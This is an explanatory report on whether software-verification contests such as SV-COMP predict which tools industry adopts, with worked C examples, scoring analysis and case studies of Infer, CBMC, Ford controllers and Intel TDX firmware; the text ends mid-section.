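# Do verification contests predict which formal methods industry adopts?

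## What do verification contests measure, and what counts as industrial adoption?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property for all the inputs the proof covers. Testing, by contrast, supports conclusions only about the inputs that were run. Several research communities build formal verification tools, and many of them hold regular contests in which the tools compete on a shared set of problems. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, apply formal verification to their own products, as do the maintainers of some cryptographic libraries, the code that encrypts and signs data for other programs. These organisations often rely on different tools from the ones that win contests, so it is unclear how useful a good contest result is to someone who has software to secure.

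### A small example

Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. At each step it needs the position midway between two others, which the C function `midpoint` below computes.

```c
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}

int main(void) {
    int low  = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();   /* any value */
    int high = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();   /* any value */
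    if (low < 0 || high < low) return 0;  /* assumption */
    int m = midpoint(low, high);
    if (m < low || m > high) reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

A specification states precisely what a program must do or never do. A reasonable one for `midpoint` requires that, whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result lies between the two inputs and no addition overflows. An addition overflows when the sum exceeds the largest number an `int` can hold (2,147,483,647 on most machines). The function looks right and passes every test with small numbers, but it fails when both inputs are 1,500,000,000. The sum is too large, a typical machine wraps it round to a negative number, and the function returns −647,483,648. Testing all of the permitted pairs, of which there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, would take 73 years at a billion pairs a second.

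A verifier is a tool that takes a program and a property and answers true, false or unknown. One common method is bounded model checking, which translates all executions up to a fixed number of loop steps into one logical formula. For overflow in `midpoint` the formula is short:

0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2³¹ − 1  and  low + high > 2³¹ − 1

If a pair of numbers satisfies the formula, it exposes a defect, so the verifier returns false and can print the pair. If a programmer rewrites the sum as `low + (high - low) / 2`, the result can never exceed `high`, so the matching formula has no solution and the verifier returns true. Because the code has no loops, the bound excludes no executions. The verifier returns "unknown" in the remaining cases, such as when it runs out of time or memory. A verifier can also be wrong, either by reporting a defect that does not exist (a false alarm) or by reporting that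 a faulty program is correct (a wrong proof).

The `main` function in the example is a proof harness, which is code that someone writes around a function so that a verifier can check that function on its own, with its inputs and assumptions spelled out. Contest programs have the same structure. For many of them, the property to check is that no execution calls `reach_error`, which SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* writes as `G ! call(reach_error())`.

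### Three layers of tools, and their contests

The lowest-level tools are SAT and SMT solvers. A SAT solver determines whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and other theories. The overflow formula above is a small SMT problem. Most verifiers call one of these solvers, so the solver's speed limits how fast the verifier can run.

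The SAT Competition covers the simpler kind of formula. In the 2026 main track, each solver has 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory for each of 300 to 600 problems, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The SAT Competition (2026) ranks solvers by average running time, counting an unsolved problem as twice the time limit. Each main-track team must also submit 20 new problems. For a formula with no solution, a solver must output a proof, which a formally verified checker then examines.

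SMT-COMP is the counterpart for SMT solvers. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, set a 20-minute limit per problem and say they prefer "real-world" problems, meaning those with an application outside SMT research. One track replays the series of queries a verifier would send to its solver, which is close to how verifiers use solvers in practice.

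Automatic program verifiers form the middle layer. They work on source code and, once started, run without human help. Their main contest is SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, which ranks verifiers for C and Java. Static analysers are closely related tools that inspect code without running it and report likely defects, usually with no guarantee of finding them all.

The tools at the top leave much of the work to people. A deductive verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or F*, proves that code satisfies annotations that people write, and a solver fills in the proof steps. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL Light, people or AI systems write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them. These tools can handle far richer specifications than "never calls `reach_error`", but they require skilled labour.

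That labour makes them hard to rank. VerifyThis, the best-known contest at this layer, relies on human judges. According to *VerifyThis 2026* (Ayoun, 2026), organisers pose challenges in natural language and pseudocode, and teams of up to two people write the specification, the program and the proof with any tool they like, including AI. LMF (2026), a laboratory whose members won two of the prizes, counted 24 teams at the 2026 edition. Judges look for correctness, completeness and elegance. Farrell reports that at the 2022 edition the organisers interviewed each team and used a self-assessment form that the team had filled in. A result at VerifyThis therefore reflects the team at least as much as the tool.

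No large contest with automatic scoring appears to rank deductive verifiers or proof assistants against each other on industrial code. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar for organisers and stakeholders of fifteen major contests, none of which does this. The seminar was about automated reasoning, though, so its list would tend to miss contests for interactive tools. The nearest thing is a leaderboard for Verus, but it ranks AI systems that all write proofs for Verus. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes its 849 tasks, which come from verified operating-system kernels, storage systems and similar projects. Lean also has a public leaderboard with automatic checking, but it uses mathematical problems.

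### How SV-COMP works

SV-COMP is thus the contest that comes closest to ranking tools on the job a company would give them. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report 36,402 verification tasks in C for the 2026 edition, up from 33,353 a year earlier, and 1,731 in Java. A verification task is one contest item: a program, a property and the expected answer. The C tasks cover six properties:

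- the program never calls a given function;
- it uses memory safely;
- it frees all its memory before it ends;
- arithmetic on signed integers never overflows;
- parallel threads never race for the same data;
- the program always terminates.

One program can supply several tasks with different expected answers. *Advances in Automatic Software Verification* (Beyer, 2020) includes the task file for a program named `floppy`. The expected answer is true for the property that forbids a certain function call and false for memory safety, because the program loses track of memory it has allocated.

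Each run has 15 GB of memory and 15 minutes of CPU time on four processing units. CPU time is added up across the units, so a verifier that keeps all four busy reaches the limit in less than four minutes. The competition's scripts then compare the verifier's answer with the expected one and award points.

| Verifier's answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True (the property holds) | +2 | −32 (wrong proof) |
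| False (the property fails) | +1 | −16 (false alarm) |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

The penalties discourage guessing. If an answer of "true" is right with probability p, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 16/17, or about 94 per cent. The threshold for "false" is the same. Although strict for a contest, this threshold is lax for a safety argument. A tool that answered "true" correctly 19 times and wrongly once would still gain six points, but a company that relied on all twenty answers would ship a faulty program.

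As a further safeguard, SV-COMP normally requires a verifier to submit a witness with its answer. The witness is a file that records either how the defect arises or facts that support the proof, and a separate tool called a validator must confirm it before the verifier earns its points. The 2026 rules require no witness for a "true" answer on memory safety, or on programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or heap structures, because the formats or validators are not ready. Industrial C code tends to be difficult in these same areas. A "true" answer there counts as correct if it matches the answer key, which a company checking new code does not have.

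The choice of tasks matters as much as the points. SoftwareSystems, one of the six families of C tasks, draws on real systems, including Linux device drivers, an AWS library and the Intel TDX Module. It has 4,394 tasks, about 12 per cent of the total. The overall score weights each family equally, so a verifier that scored zero on this family could still get roughly five sixths of the available points. The organisers want more industrial tasks and have been adding them. The Intel set grew from 146 to 836 tasks in a year.

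All tasks are public, and teams can repeatedly submit improved versions of their tools during a training phase before the final run. Beyer and Strejček count 7.5 million verification runs in the 2026 training phase, compared with about 1.07 million in one complete final execution. The training phase helps developers find bugs in both tools and tasks, but it also lets them tune a tool to the tasks used in the final run. A panel at the seminar that Fichte and colleagues document raised the concern that, in contests generally, problem sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, repeated use of those sets encourages overfitting, and a different mix of problems can change the ranking.

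One of the seven objectives that Beyer and Strejček list for SV-COMP is to bring new verification methods into industrial use sooner by showing which verifiers do well on which kinds of task. When Beyer reviewed the objectives in 2020, he cited two pieces of evidence for this one. People in industry had said it was helpful to look up the best available tools, and the competition had had industrial entrants since 2017. He did not report how many companies had chosen a tool because of its rank.

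### From a medal to software that people can rely on

In this report, adoption means repeated use of a tool on code that ships, by people other than the tool's authors. This excludes pilot studies and single proofs that a research team completes and nobody maintains. A company's interest in verification is not enough either. For example, Huawei sponsored prizes in a demonstration category of SV-COMP 2026, and a Huawei employee represented one of the verifiers, Dartagnan, but neither fact shows that Huawei's product teams run a verifier on their code.

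Assurance, by contrast, is justified confidence that the deployed system has the property its users rely on. A proof contributes to assurance only to the extent that its trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to show that the deployed system has this property, including the specification, the tools, the compiler, the hardware model and any unverified code the program calls.

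Whether contests predict assurance therefore depends on three links, and each needs its own evidence.

If contests guide industry, companies should use high-ranked tools more often than low-ranked ones. Many deductive verifiers and proof assistants have no rank, so this comparison leaves out part of industrial practice. Industrial use can also affect rank. SV-COMP added a category of AWS code in 2020, so a tool that already suited AWS's code might gain points from the new tasks.

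Adoption alone doesn't show that a verifier reduces defects, because a company can run one every day on code that had few defects to begin with. Estimating the tool's effect requires a comparison with similar code that went without it, or at least a record of the defects it found that tests and reviews had missed. Firms that invest in proofs probably invest in testing too, so the effect of the proofs is hard to isolate.

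A proof that a function meets its specification may not establish the property users need, as `midpoint` shows. If its body is replaced with `return low;`, the result still lies between the inputs and nothing overflows, so both parts of the specification hold and a verifier correctly returns true. But a search that calls this function no longer halves the list. Depending on how the programmer wrote the loop, the search advances one entry at a time or never finishes.

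## Which contest tools are used in industry, and where did they rank?

Ultimate Automizer (UAutomizer), a verifier from the University of Freiburg, was the overall winner for C programs at SV-COMP 2026. According to Ultimate's *Awards* page, it also won in 2016, in 2017 and every year from 2023 to 2025. Beyer and Strejček report that it scored 31,472 of a possible 60,609 points in 2026, with 7 false alarms and 3 wrong proofs. CPAchecker, from LMU Munich, came second with 27,979 points, and Symbiotic, from Masaryk University in Brno, came third with 25,471.

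A company might reasonably prefer the runner-up, CPAchecker, to the winner, UAutomizer. CPAchecker solved 21,632 tasks to UAutomizer's 16,550, and made 4 mistakes, all false alarms, to UAutomizer's 10. UAutomizer won because the six task families count equally and it did much better on termination, overflows and parallel programs. CPAchecker did better on the other three, including SoftwareSystems, which draws on real systems code.

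### Results on real systems code

UAutomizer came fourth in SoftwareSystems, with 730 of a possible 7,140 points. Mopsa, a verifier from Inria and the University of Lille, won with 2,746 points, or 38 per cent of the maximum, followed by Symbiotic with 2,614 and CPAchecker with 1,496.

This ranking looks like the one a company should consult, but it depends heavily on how the organisers group the tasks. SoftwareSystems has 16 groups, sorted by property and by the software they come from, and each group has equal weight whatever its size. A group with n tasks, on which a verifier scores s points, therefore adds this much to the family score:

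(s / n) × (4,394 / 16)

The largest group has 2,318 tasks from Linux device drivers, and another has 8 tasks from large drivers. Five groups come from uthash, a small hash-table library for C. Together, they contain 150 tasks, about 3 per cent of the family, but account for five sixteenths of the weight.

In the group scores published by SV-COMP (2026), Mopsa's 3,456 points on the largest driver group added about 409 points to its family score, while its 50 points on 27 uthash overflow tasks added about 509. In all, uthash tasks account for roughly half of Mopsa's winning total. UAutomizer scored zero in ten of the 16 groups but earned 2,731 points on the largest driver group. For a company that writes drivers, the two tools are much closer than their family scores of 2,746 for Mopsa and 730 for UAutomizer suggest.

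### Rank beside use

The table lists each tool's 2026 results and its links with industry. "Unranked" means the tool ran without a supporting team, which excludes it from the official ranking. The last column uses the definition of adoption given earlier.

| Tool | Overall score, C (max. 60,609) | SoftwareSystems (max. 7,140) | Link with industry | Adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 (1st) | 730 (4th) | Bosch | Not established |
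| CPAchecker | 27,979 (2nd) | 1,496 (3rd) | Linux driver verification | Not established |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 (3rd) | 2,614 (2nd) | Red Hat | Not established |
| ESBMC-kind | 23,964 (4th) | 14 | Arm firmware | Not established |
| Mopsa | 22,079 (6th) | 2,746 (1st) | Academic team | Not established |
| CBMC | 11,066 (unranked) | −1,690 (unranked) | Amazon | Yes |
| Infer | No score | −28,819 (unranked) | Meta and others | Yes |
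| Dartagnan | No score; 2nd in Concurrency | No score | Huawei employee represents it | Not established |
| PROTON | No score; 1st in Termination | No score | Tata Consultancy Services employee represents it | Not established |
| JBMC | Java only: 1,561 of 2,821 (1st) | Not applicable | Diffblue employee represents it | Not established |

The two tools with the clearest record of adoption, CBMC and Infer, both have negative scores on real systems code. Neither tool had a team supporting it in 2026, which makes the comparison less fair, so the scores alone don't show that the contest ranks tools almost in reverse order of usefulness.

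### Tools that run without a team

Beyer and Strejček count 74 verifiers in the 2026 edition, 29 of them without an active team. The organisers keep running these 29 from earlier archives, without the repairs that active teams make to their own tools during the training phase.

Tools with commercial backing are common in this group. *The Static Analyzer Infer in SV-COMP* (Kettl and Lemberger, 2022) lists six other commercial verifiers in that year's contest: 2LS, CBMC, Crux, Frama-C, VeriAbs and VeriFuzz. Five of them are still in the 2026 results, all without active teams, so a low score may reflect an old version or an unsuitable configuration.

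Witness formats also handicap some older tools, which can't produce witnesses in the newer format that SV-COMP now expects for "true" answers. The organisers reduce the problem by accepting the old format from unsupported verifiers. A correct answer with a missing or unconfirmed witness earns zero points, not a negative score, so CBMC's −1,690 must come from wrong answers.

Most of the points CBMC lost seem to be due to false alarms. Its "false" answers scored −2,932 across all C tasks, while its "true" answers scored 13,998. In SoftwareSystems, most of the loss came from a small group of 29 programs from coreutils, the standard Linux command-line utilities, none of which contains an overflow. CBMC scored −112 on that group, which implies at least seven false alarms. After weighting, the group lowered CBMC's score by about 1,060 points, while its −4,843 on the largest driver group lowered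 it by only about 574.

Amazon uses CBMC on its own code, but the tool did poorly even on tasks from an Amazon library. It scored 99 of 536 points, behind nine other verifiers.

A tool can still score well without a team supporting it. VeriAbsL, a variant of VeriAbs that also ran without a team, scored 14,404 in ReachSafety, the largest family, and would have beaten the gold medallist, CPAchecker, which scored 12,866. Lack of support therefore plausibly explains only part of CBMC's result. A fairer test would run a current version of CBMC with the harnesses and settings that Amazon's engineers use.

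### How Infer works

Infer has by far the worst contest scores in the table, but its use is among the best documented. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) traces it from academic research to Monoidics, a start-up that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2013. Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015.

Infer's original method for checking memory is called bi-abduction. It analyses each function separately and works out a contract for it, consisting of a precondition (what must hold before the call) and a postcondition (what holds afterwards). Consider this code:

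```c
int length(struct item *p) {
    return p->length;
}

int padded_length(int key) {
    struct item *p = find(key);   /* may return null */
    return length(p) + 1;
}
```

Infer starts its analysis of `length` with no information about `p`. Reading `p->length` is safe only if `p` points to an item in memory, so Infer makes that requirement the function's precondition. It analyzes `find` separately and records that it can return null. When Infer reaches `padded_length`, it combines the two contracts, finds that a null pointer would violate the precondition of `length`, and reports the call.

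The contracts are formulas of separation logic, a logic for describing parts of memory. At each call, the tool knows a description A of the current memory and the precondition B of the function about to run. It looks for two further formulas, M and F, such that

A ∗ M ⊢ B ∗ F

The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate parts of memory, and ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. M is whatever was missing from A, and it becomes part of the calling function's precondition. F describes the memory that the call leaves alone. Solving for both M and F lets the tool analyse a fragment of a program without seeing the rest. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* describes this property as unique among the methods in its field.

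Distefano and colleagues describe an error that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A function could return a null that originated several calls down, and the code that received it read from it without checking. Infer's explanation of the error had 61 steps. The team reported this and 14 other defects to OpenSSL, which fixed them all.

Many simpler tools cannot find defects like this. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer static analyzer* compares Infer with three other open-source analysers and notes that two of them analyse one function at a time, while the third analyses only within a single file. In 2017 the Infer team examined fixes for several kinds of defect and found that, for null pointers, data races and security issues, more than half of the fixes concerned defects that spanned several functions.

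Separate contracts also make the analysis fast. When a programmer changes a few functions, Infer does not have to reanalyze the whole code base. The team aims for 15 to 20 minutes on a typical change, while a run on a whole app can take more than an hour.

### What happened at Meta

Infer's first deployment at Facebook failed. The tool ran every night on the entire Android code base, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the developers who seemed best placed to handle them. The developers fixed almost none. The team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false positives, so accuracy did not seem to be the main obstacle.

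The team then moved the same analysis into code review. Infer checked each change that developers submitted and posted comments beside the code, normally only about problems the change had introduced. The share of reports that developers fixed rose from near zero to over 70 per cent. In its post announcing the tool's release, Facebook put the figure at about 80 per cent for the preceding months.

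Developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report from a nightly run interrupted their work and made them turn to unfamiliar code, while a comment during review arrived when they were already thinking about the change. The review comment was also more likely to reach the right person, because it is easier to identify who introduced a new defect than who introduced an old one.

Distefano and colleagues report that, by 2019, developers had fixed more than 100,000 issues reported by Infer before the code reached production. Most of these developers had no part in building the tool, so this counts as full adoption. Distefano and colleagues also name Amazon, Spotify and Mozilla as users, and Kettl and Lemberger add Microsoft, but neither paper describes how those companies run Infer.

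The Meta figures come from Infer's makers. The fix rate counts the reports that developers acted on, some of which may have been harmless, so it isn't a defect rate. The Infer team avoids making claims about the true rate of false reports because, it says, nobody could judge every report while the code keeps changing. The figures also lack a comparison with similar code that Infer did not check. They are strong evidence that developers found the reports worth acting on, but weaker evidence about how many failures Infer prevented.

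A case study submitted to REF, the United Kingdom's assessment of university research, describes Infer's core engine as a faithful version of the published method. But the team has been willing to give up proof where developers needed something sooner. RacerD, Infer's analysis for data races, began as a tool for proving that code had none. About a year before a planned launch, Android engineers asked for help with a conversion to parallel code. The team then dropped the goal of proof and built an analysis that aims to report real races.

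### Infer's contest entry

Meta did not enter Infer in SV-COMP. Kettl and Lemberger wrote a wrapper around version 1.1.0 to compare the tool with academic verifiers. Both work in the Munich laboratory led by Dirk Beyer, the contest's co-chair. The wrapper had to convert Infer's list of warnings into the contest's answers, and the results depend heavily on this conversion.

Infer can check whether a program can call a given function, but Kettl and Lemberger found this analysis very imprecise. Their wrapper instead replaces each call to `reach_error` with a statement that always overflows and then runs Infer's overflow check. If Infer reports an overflow, the wrapper returns "false". If Infer reports nothing, the wrapper returns "true" with a witness that has no useful content. The wrapper therefore presents a lack of warnings as proof, although at Meta it means only that there is nothing to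 discuss.

Some of the errors come from Infer itself. Kettl and Lemberger tested it on a program with a function that overflows but is called only under a condition that is never met, and Infer still raised an alarm. In another test, Infer detected an overflow on a loop's first pass. When they added a statement at the end of the loop body, after the overflow, Infer reported the program as safe, even though the statement could not affect the first pass.

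Infer, unsupported and unranked, had these scores in 2026:

| Family | Infer's score | Maximum | Gold medallist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachSafety | −131,447 | 23,331 | 12,866 (CPAchecker) |
| NoOverflows | −77,663 | 13,281 | 11,049 (UParalizer) |
| SoftwareSystems | −28,819 | 7,140 | 2,746 (Mopsa) |
| Concurrency | −8,297 | 5,656 | 4,630 (Deagle) |
| MemSafety | No score | 6,529 | 4,738 (Symbiotic) |
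| Termination | No score | 3,734 | 3,368 (PROTON) |

False alarms explain much of Infer's low score. All 6,789 programs in the ReachSafety group Hardness are correct, and Infer scored −104,028 on them. Under the scoring rules, it must have raised between 6,502 and 6,533 false alarms to get that score. Results on real code were similar. Infer scored −448 on the 29 coreutils overflow tasks, which means it raised false alarms on 28 of them.

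Infer is best known for finding memory errors, but it has no score in the family devoted to them. It probably would not have done well there. On the memory-safety tasks from uthash, which are part of SoftwareSystems, it scored −466 out of a possible 47.

Speed was Infer's main strength in the contest. Of the 8,000 tasks it answered in 2022, it finished about 6,000 in under a second each. That speed makes it possible to use Infer in code review at Meta, but it earned Infer no points in SV-COMP, which uses running time only to break ties.

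### When an alarm is worth raising

The scoring rules would penalise Infer even if it were much more accurate, because raising alarms pays only if fewer than 1 in 17 are false. Suppose that a tool raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are real and 20 false, roughly the rate that the Infer team believed it had reached. Its score is

80 × 1 − 20 × 16 = −240

A tool that reported nothing and answered "unknown" each time would score zero and rank higher.

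The trade-off for developers differs from the one in SV-COMP's scoring. Let v be the benefit of a real alarm, c the harm from a false one, and p the share of alarms that are real. The average net benefit of an alarm is pv − (1 − p)c, which is positive whenever c/v is less than p/(1 − p). If 80 of 100 alarms are real, that limit is 4, so the alarms are worth having as long as a false one does less than four times as much harm as a real one does good. SV-COMP's scoring in effect sets c/v at 16. In code review it's probably far below 1, because a developer can often dismiss a bad comment in minutes, whereas a crash in a released app may take days to trace and fix.

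The contest also scores each program as a whole, while developers judge each warning separately. If Infer makes one false report about a correct program, its answer for the whole task counts as wrong. In code review, the same report would be one comment among several, often about code the developer had just written and could easily judge.

None of this makes Infer a good verifier. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), an independent evaluation, tested three releases on vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Version 1.2 performed best, with 1,003 correct reports and 505 false ones, but it still missed about nine vulnerabilities in ten. Version 1.1 found 345 of the vulnerabilities, under 4 per cent, and version 1.3, the newest, found 830 but raised 872 false alarms.

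Under SV-COMP's rules, the reports from version 1.2 would score 1,003 − 505 × 16 = −7,077. If a wrapper also treated each missed vulnerability as a proof of correctness, as the contest entry does when Infer reports nothing, the score would fall by at least another 280,000 points. A company that wants help finding defects can ignore that second penalty, but it matters to one that wants to know whether its code is safe, because a lack of warnings from Infer is very weak evidence of safety. Infer's contest scores therefore reflect a real weakness, but it matters little for how Meta uses the tool.

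### Companies on the teams

Of the verifiers with active teams in the 2026 list, only three have a representative who works for a company, and all three won medals. JBMC, represented by an employee of the British software company Diffblue, won the Java contest. PROTON, represented by Tata Consultancy Services, won in Termination with 3,368 of 3,734 points. Dartagnan, represented by Huawei's research centre in Dresden, took second place in Concurrency with 3,516 of 5,656 points.

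These results show that companies employ people who build good verifiers, but not that other engineers at those companies use those verifiers. Industry researchers can enter contests for the same reasons university researchers do.

JBMC's medal is also weak evidence of which Java tool a company should choose. JBMC produced 13 wrong proofs, the most of the three medallists. GDart, which finished 91 points behind, produced one, and third-placed JLiSA produced none. JBMC led comfortably in checking whether programs can fail with an unhandled exception, scoring 1,130 of 1,457 points. But it scored only 283 of 1,286 in checking whether a program's own assertions always hold, while two other tools each scored 753.

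Huawei's prize category gives a more direct hint of how a ranking can change when a company takes an interest in the tasks. It had 66 tasks, selected from the Concurrency family. Dartagnan had the best score, 71 of 123, but could not win money because a Huawei employee was on its team. Goblint won first prize with 34 points, CPAchecker second with 3, and UGemCutter third with 1. Deagle, which won gold in the full family, scored −11. With so few tasks, a few wrong answers can change the order, and Dartagnan's team may have known more than others about what Huawei wanted. Still, a buyer who had relied on the Concurrency medal would have chosen a tool that scored lower on these tasks than one that answered "unknown" every time.

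### The top four and their industrial links

The strongest potential evidence that the contest predicts adoption is that the four verifiers ranked highest overall all have some connection with industrial code. UAutomizer's Ultimate framework is connected with Bosch, CPAchecker with the verification of Linux drivers, Symbiotic with Red Hat, and ESBMC with Arm's Realm Management Monitor, firmware that isolates confidential virtual machines from the rest of a system. CBMC is also connected with the Arm firmware, despite its low rank.

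A tool's connection to industry may be anything from a joint research project, which would not count as adoption, to a check that runs on every release. Telling the two apart requires a record of who runs the tool now, how often, and whether the company kept using it after the researchers left.

The contest's results on driver tasks only modestly support the idea that the best-placed tool is the natural choice. On the largest group of driver tasks in 2026, Mopsa scored 3,456 of 4,440 points, Goblint 3,132, CPA-BAM-BnB (an unsupported relative of CPAchecker) 3,116, and CPAchecker 2,891. A team that chose CPAchecker for drivers would have had a capable tool, but not the highest-scoring one.

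How well rank predicts use therefore depends a good deal on these four cases. If companies run all four tools routinely, high-ranked verifiers do reach industry, and the contest's scoring and the lack of team support help explain why CBMC and Infer are exceptions. If the four cases are mostly research projects, the only tools with documented adoption are CBMC and Infer, which the contest does not rank.

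## How do contest tools perform on companies' own code?

A company can't tell from a contest score how well a verifier will work on code that nobody has prepared for it. According to SV-COMP, after the submission deadline organisers and participants remove some of the contest programs and make technical changes to others, such as simplifying the C code.

Three groups of researchers have run contest tools on code from Ford, Intel and Amazon. At Ford and Intel, most tools did badly, often because they could not read the code. At Intel and Amazon, changing the harness sometimes affected the results more than changing the tool.

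### Two car controllers

*Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, 2020) tested 11 verifiers from SV-COMP 2019 on two prototype controllers from the Ford Motor Company. One controls when a car's driveline opens and closes, and the other calculates the torque that the clutch and engine should deliver. Simulink, a modelling tool, generated 1,354 and 2,517 lines of C from diagrams of the two controllers.

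The programs are short but hard to analyse. They mix floating-point arithmetic with pointers and operations on single bits, and they exchange data through global variables, 273 in one program and 775 in the other. The researchers turned Ford's written requirements into 179 properties by hand. All but five are invariants, which must hold in every state the program can reach. Each verifier had two hours of CPU time per property, eight times the contest's limit, and ran with the settings its developers had chosen for SV-COMP.

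| Tool | Requirements settled |
|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedValidator (commercial) | 80% |
| CBMC with a k-induction wrapper | 63% |
| CBMC, UltimateTaipan | about 20% each |
| ESBMC | 10% |
| CPAchecker, DepthK, PeSCo, Symbiotic, UAutomizer, UltimateKojak | at most 5% each |
| 2LS, SMACK | 0% |

A requirement counts as settled if the tool returned true or false, whether or not the result was right. Most of the other runs ended because the tool ran out of time or memory, but bugs were common too. 2LS crashed on every task. UAutomizer failed on 38 tasks for the clutch controller because it did not recognise a named constant. SMACK returned no answers, probably because its default settings examine only one pass through each loop.

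### How k-induction works

CBMC's result rose from about 20 to 63 per cent when Westhofen and colleagues added a small program that runs it repeatedly on modified code. This program uses k-induction, a method that suits controllers particularly well.

A controller reads its sensors, calculates its outputs and repeats until the driver switches off the car. CBMC, a bounded model checker, can find a defect in the first ten or hundred passes through this loop, but on its own it can't prove that all later passes are safe. Consider a tiny controller:

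```c
int current = 0, previous = 0;
while (1) {
    previous = current;
    current = clamp(read_pedal(), 0, 100);  /* limit to 0..100 */
    assert(previous <= 100);
}
```

The assertion always holds, because `clamp` limits each reading before the next pass copies it into `previous`. A proof by ordinary induction would need two facts:

- the property holds at the end of the first pass;
- whenever it holds at the end of one pass, it holds at the end of the next.

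The second fact, called the induction step, fails here. The verifier may start from any state in which `previous` is at most 100, including one in which `current` is 5,000. The next pass copies 5,000 into `previous` and breaks the property. The real program never reaches that state, but the property allows it because it doesn't restrict `current`.

k-induction gives the proof a longer run-up. The verifier checks the first k passes from the program's real starting state. It then looks for k successive passes that satisfy the property, followed by one that violates it. With k = 2, the later of the two good passes has already limited `current` to 100, so the pass after it can't copy a larger value into `previous`. No violation exists and the proof succeeds.

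Let P(s) mean that the property holds in state s, and T(s, s′) that one pass leads from s to s′. The induction step then searches for states that satisfy

P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

If this formula has no solution and the first k passes are safe, the property always holds. If the formula has a solution, it may be an unreachable state like the one with 5,000, so the wrapper increases k and tries again.

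The wrapper gets CBMC to do this by editing the program. It gives the variables arbitrary values before the loop, assumes the property at the start of each pass, and reports an error only if the property fails after pass k. This is simple because each Ford controller has a single endless loop with a body of limited length, and its properties can be checked at the end of each pass. A program with several nested endless loops would first need a more complicated transformation. Westhofen and colleagues call their wrapper "almost trivial" and warn that it isn't a general-purpose verifier.

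Several contest tools already offered k-induction, including ESBMC, 2LS and CPAchecker. ESBMC failed on 97 per cent of the driveline tasks, apparently because it passed faulty input to its default SMT solver. Using another solver would have avoided the problem. The low scores at Ford therefore partly reflect software bugs, which makes them weaker evidence of which proof methods suit controllers.

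### How reliable are the Ford results?

BTC EmbeddedValidator, the commercial tool, settled 143 of the 179 requirements. For most of the other 36, it proved only that the requirement holds for a limited number of steps. Its makers built it for embedded code of this kind, and it works poorly on programs that allocate memory as they run or use many standard libraries.

BTC competes with the academic tools but also uses one, since one of its five engines is a customised version of CBMC. Its success is compatible with the view that academic engines are good enough for industry once somebody adapts them to a particular kind of code. The published results do not show how many of BTC's answers came from CBMC.

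Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so Westhofen and colleagues treated BTC's answers as correct. The tools disagreed on 21 requirements. UltimateTaipan reported that 16 of them were violated, whereas BTC found that they held, and no other verifier reported those violations. If BTC was right, nearly half of UltimateTaipan's answers were wrong, and its 20 per cent figure overstates its usefulness.

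BTC's results may not always have been right. In two cases, CBMC found a violation within two steps, although BTC had proved that the property holds for ten. Both properties test whether floating-point numbers are equal, which can depend on the precision of intermediate calculations, so each tool may have been correct under its own assumptions. Witnesses did not help settle these disagreements, because validators confirmed only one witness in the entire experiment.

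The wrapped CBMC disagreed with BTC three times in about 113 answers. Under SV-COMP's penalties, it would lose 64 points for those three answers. Westhofen and colleagues argue that the contest should penalise the percentage of wrong answers, because a tool that answers often has more chances to be wrong. As with Infer, whether that would guide a company better depends on whether it wants to find defects or rely on proofs.

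The experiment covers two generated programs from one company. Both are confidential under an agreement, so other researchers can't rerun the experiment or check whether newer verifiers do better. Westhofen tested six tools on the same controllers for his master's thesis, *Verifying Automotive C Code using Modern Software Model Checkers* (2019), and reached a similar conclusion, but that was an earlier stage of the same project, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

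Nobody appears to have published a rerun on the Ford code with later versions of the tools. The nearest follow-up is a program generator for finding out which features of C code give verifiers trouble. *Configurable Benchmarks for C Model Checkers* (Fink, Berger and Katoen, 2022) describes it. The user can set the size of the generated programs and, for example, replace floating-point numbers with integers. SV-COMP's Hardness group, which makes up nearly a fifth of all C tasks, includes programs from this work. These programs contain some of the features that made Ford's code difficult, but they don't control anything.

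### Firmware that the verifiers could not read

The code for Intel's TDX Module is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests on it. The module is firmware that isolates virtual machines in a data centre from the software that hosts them. It accepts requests from untrusted programs, and a missed check could expose a customer's data to the host.

In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) derived 418 verification tasks from the unmodified code of 22 of the module's 108 interface functions. The work took ten to twelve person-months, or about two weeks per function, although much of the material can be reused for other functions. The team included an Intel researcher, and Intel supported the work with a research gift.

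Many tasks check that the firmware rejects bad requests. One function, for example, configures the encryption key of a virtual machine and expects a valid address in the processor register RCX. In simplified form, the harness that Beyer and colleagues give for it looks like this:

```c
void main() {
    setup();                          /* arbitrary firmware state  */
    ASSUME(!valid_rcx() &&            /* the address is invalid    */
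           valid_metadata() &&        /* everything else is valid  */
           valid_lifecycle());
    configure_key();                  /* the function under test   */
    ASSERT(result == INVALID_RCX);    /* it must reject the address */
    teardown();
}
```

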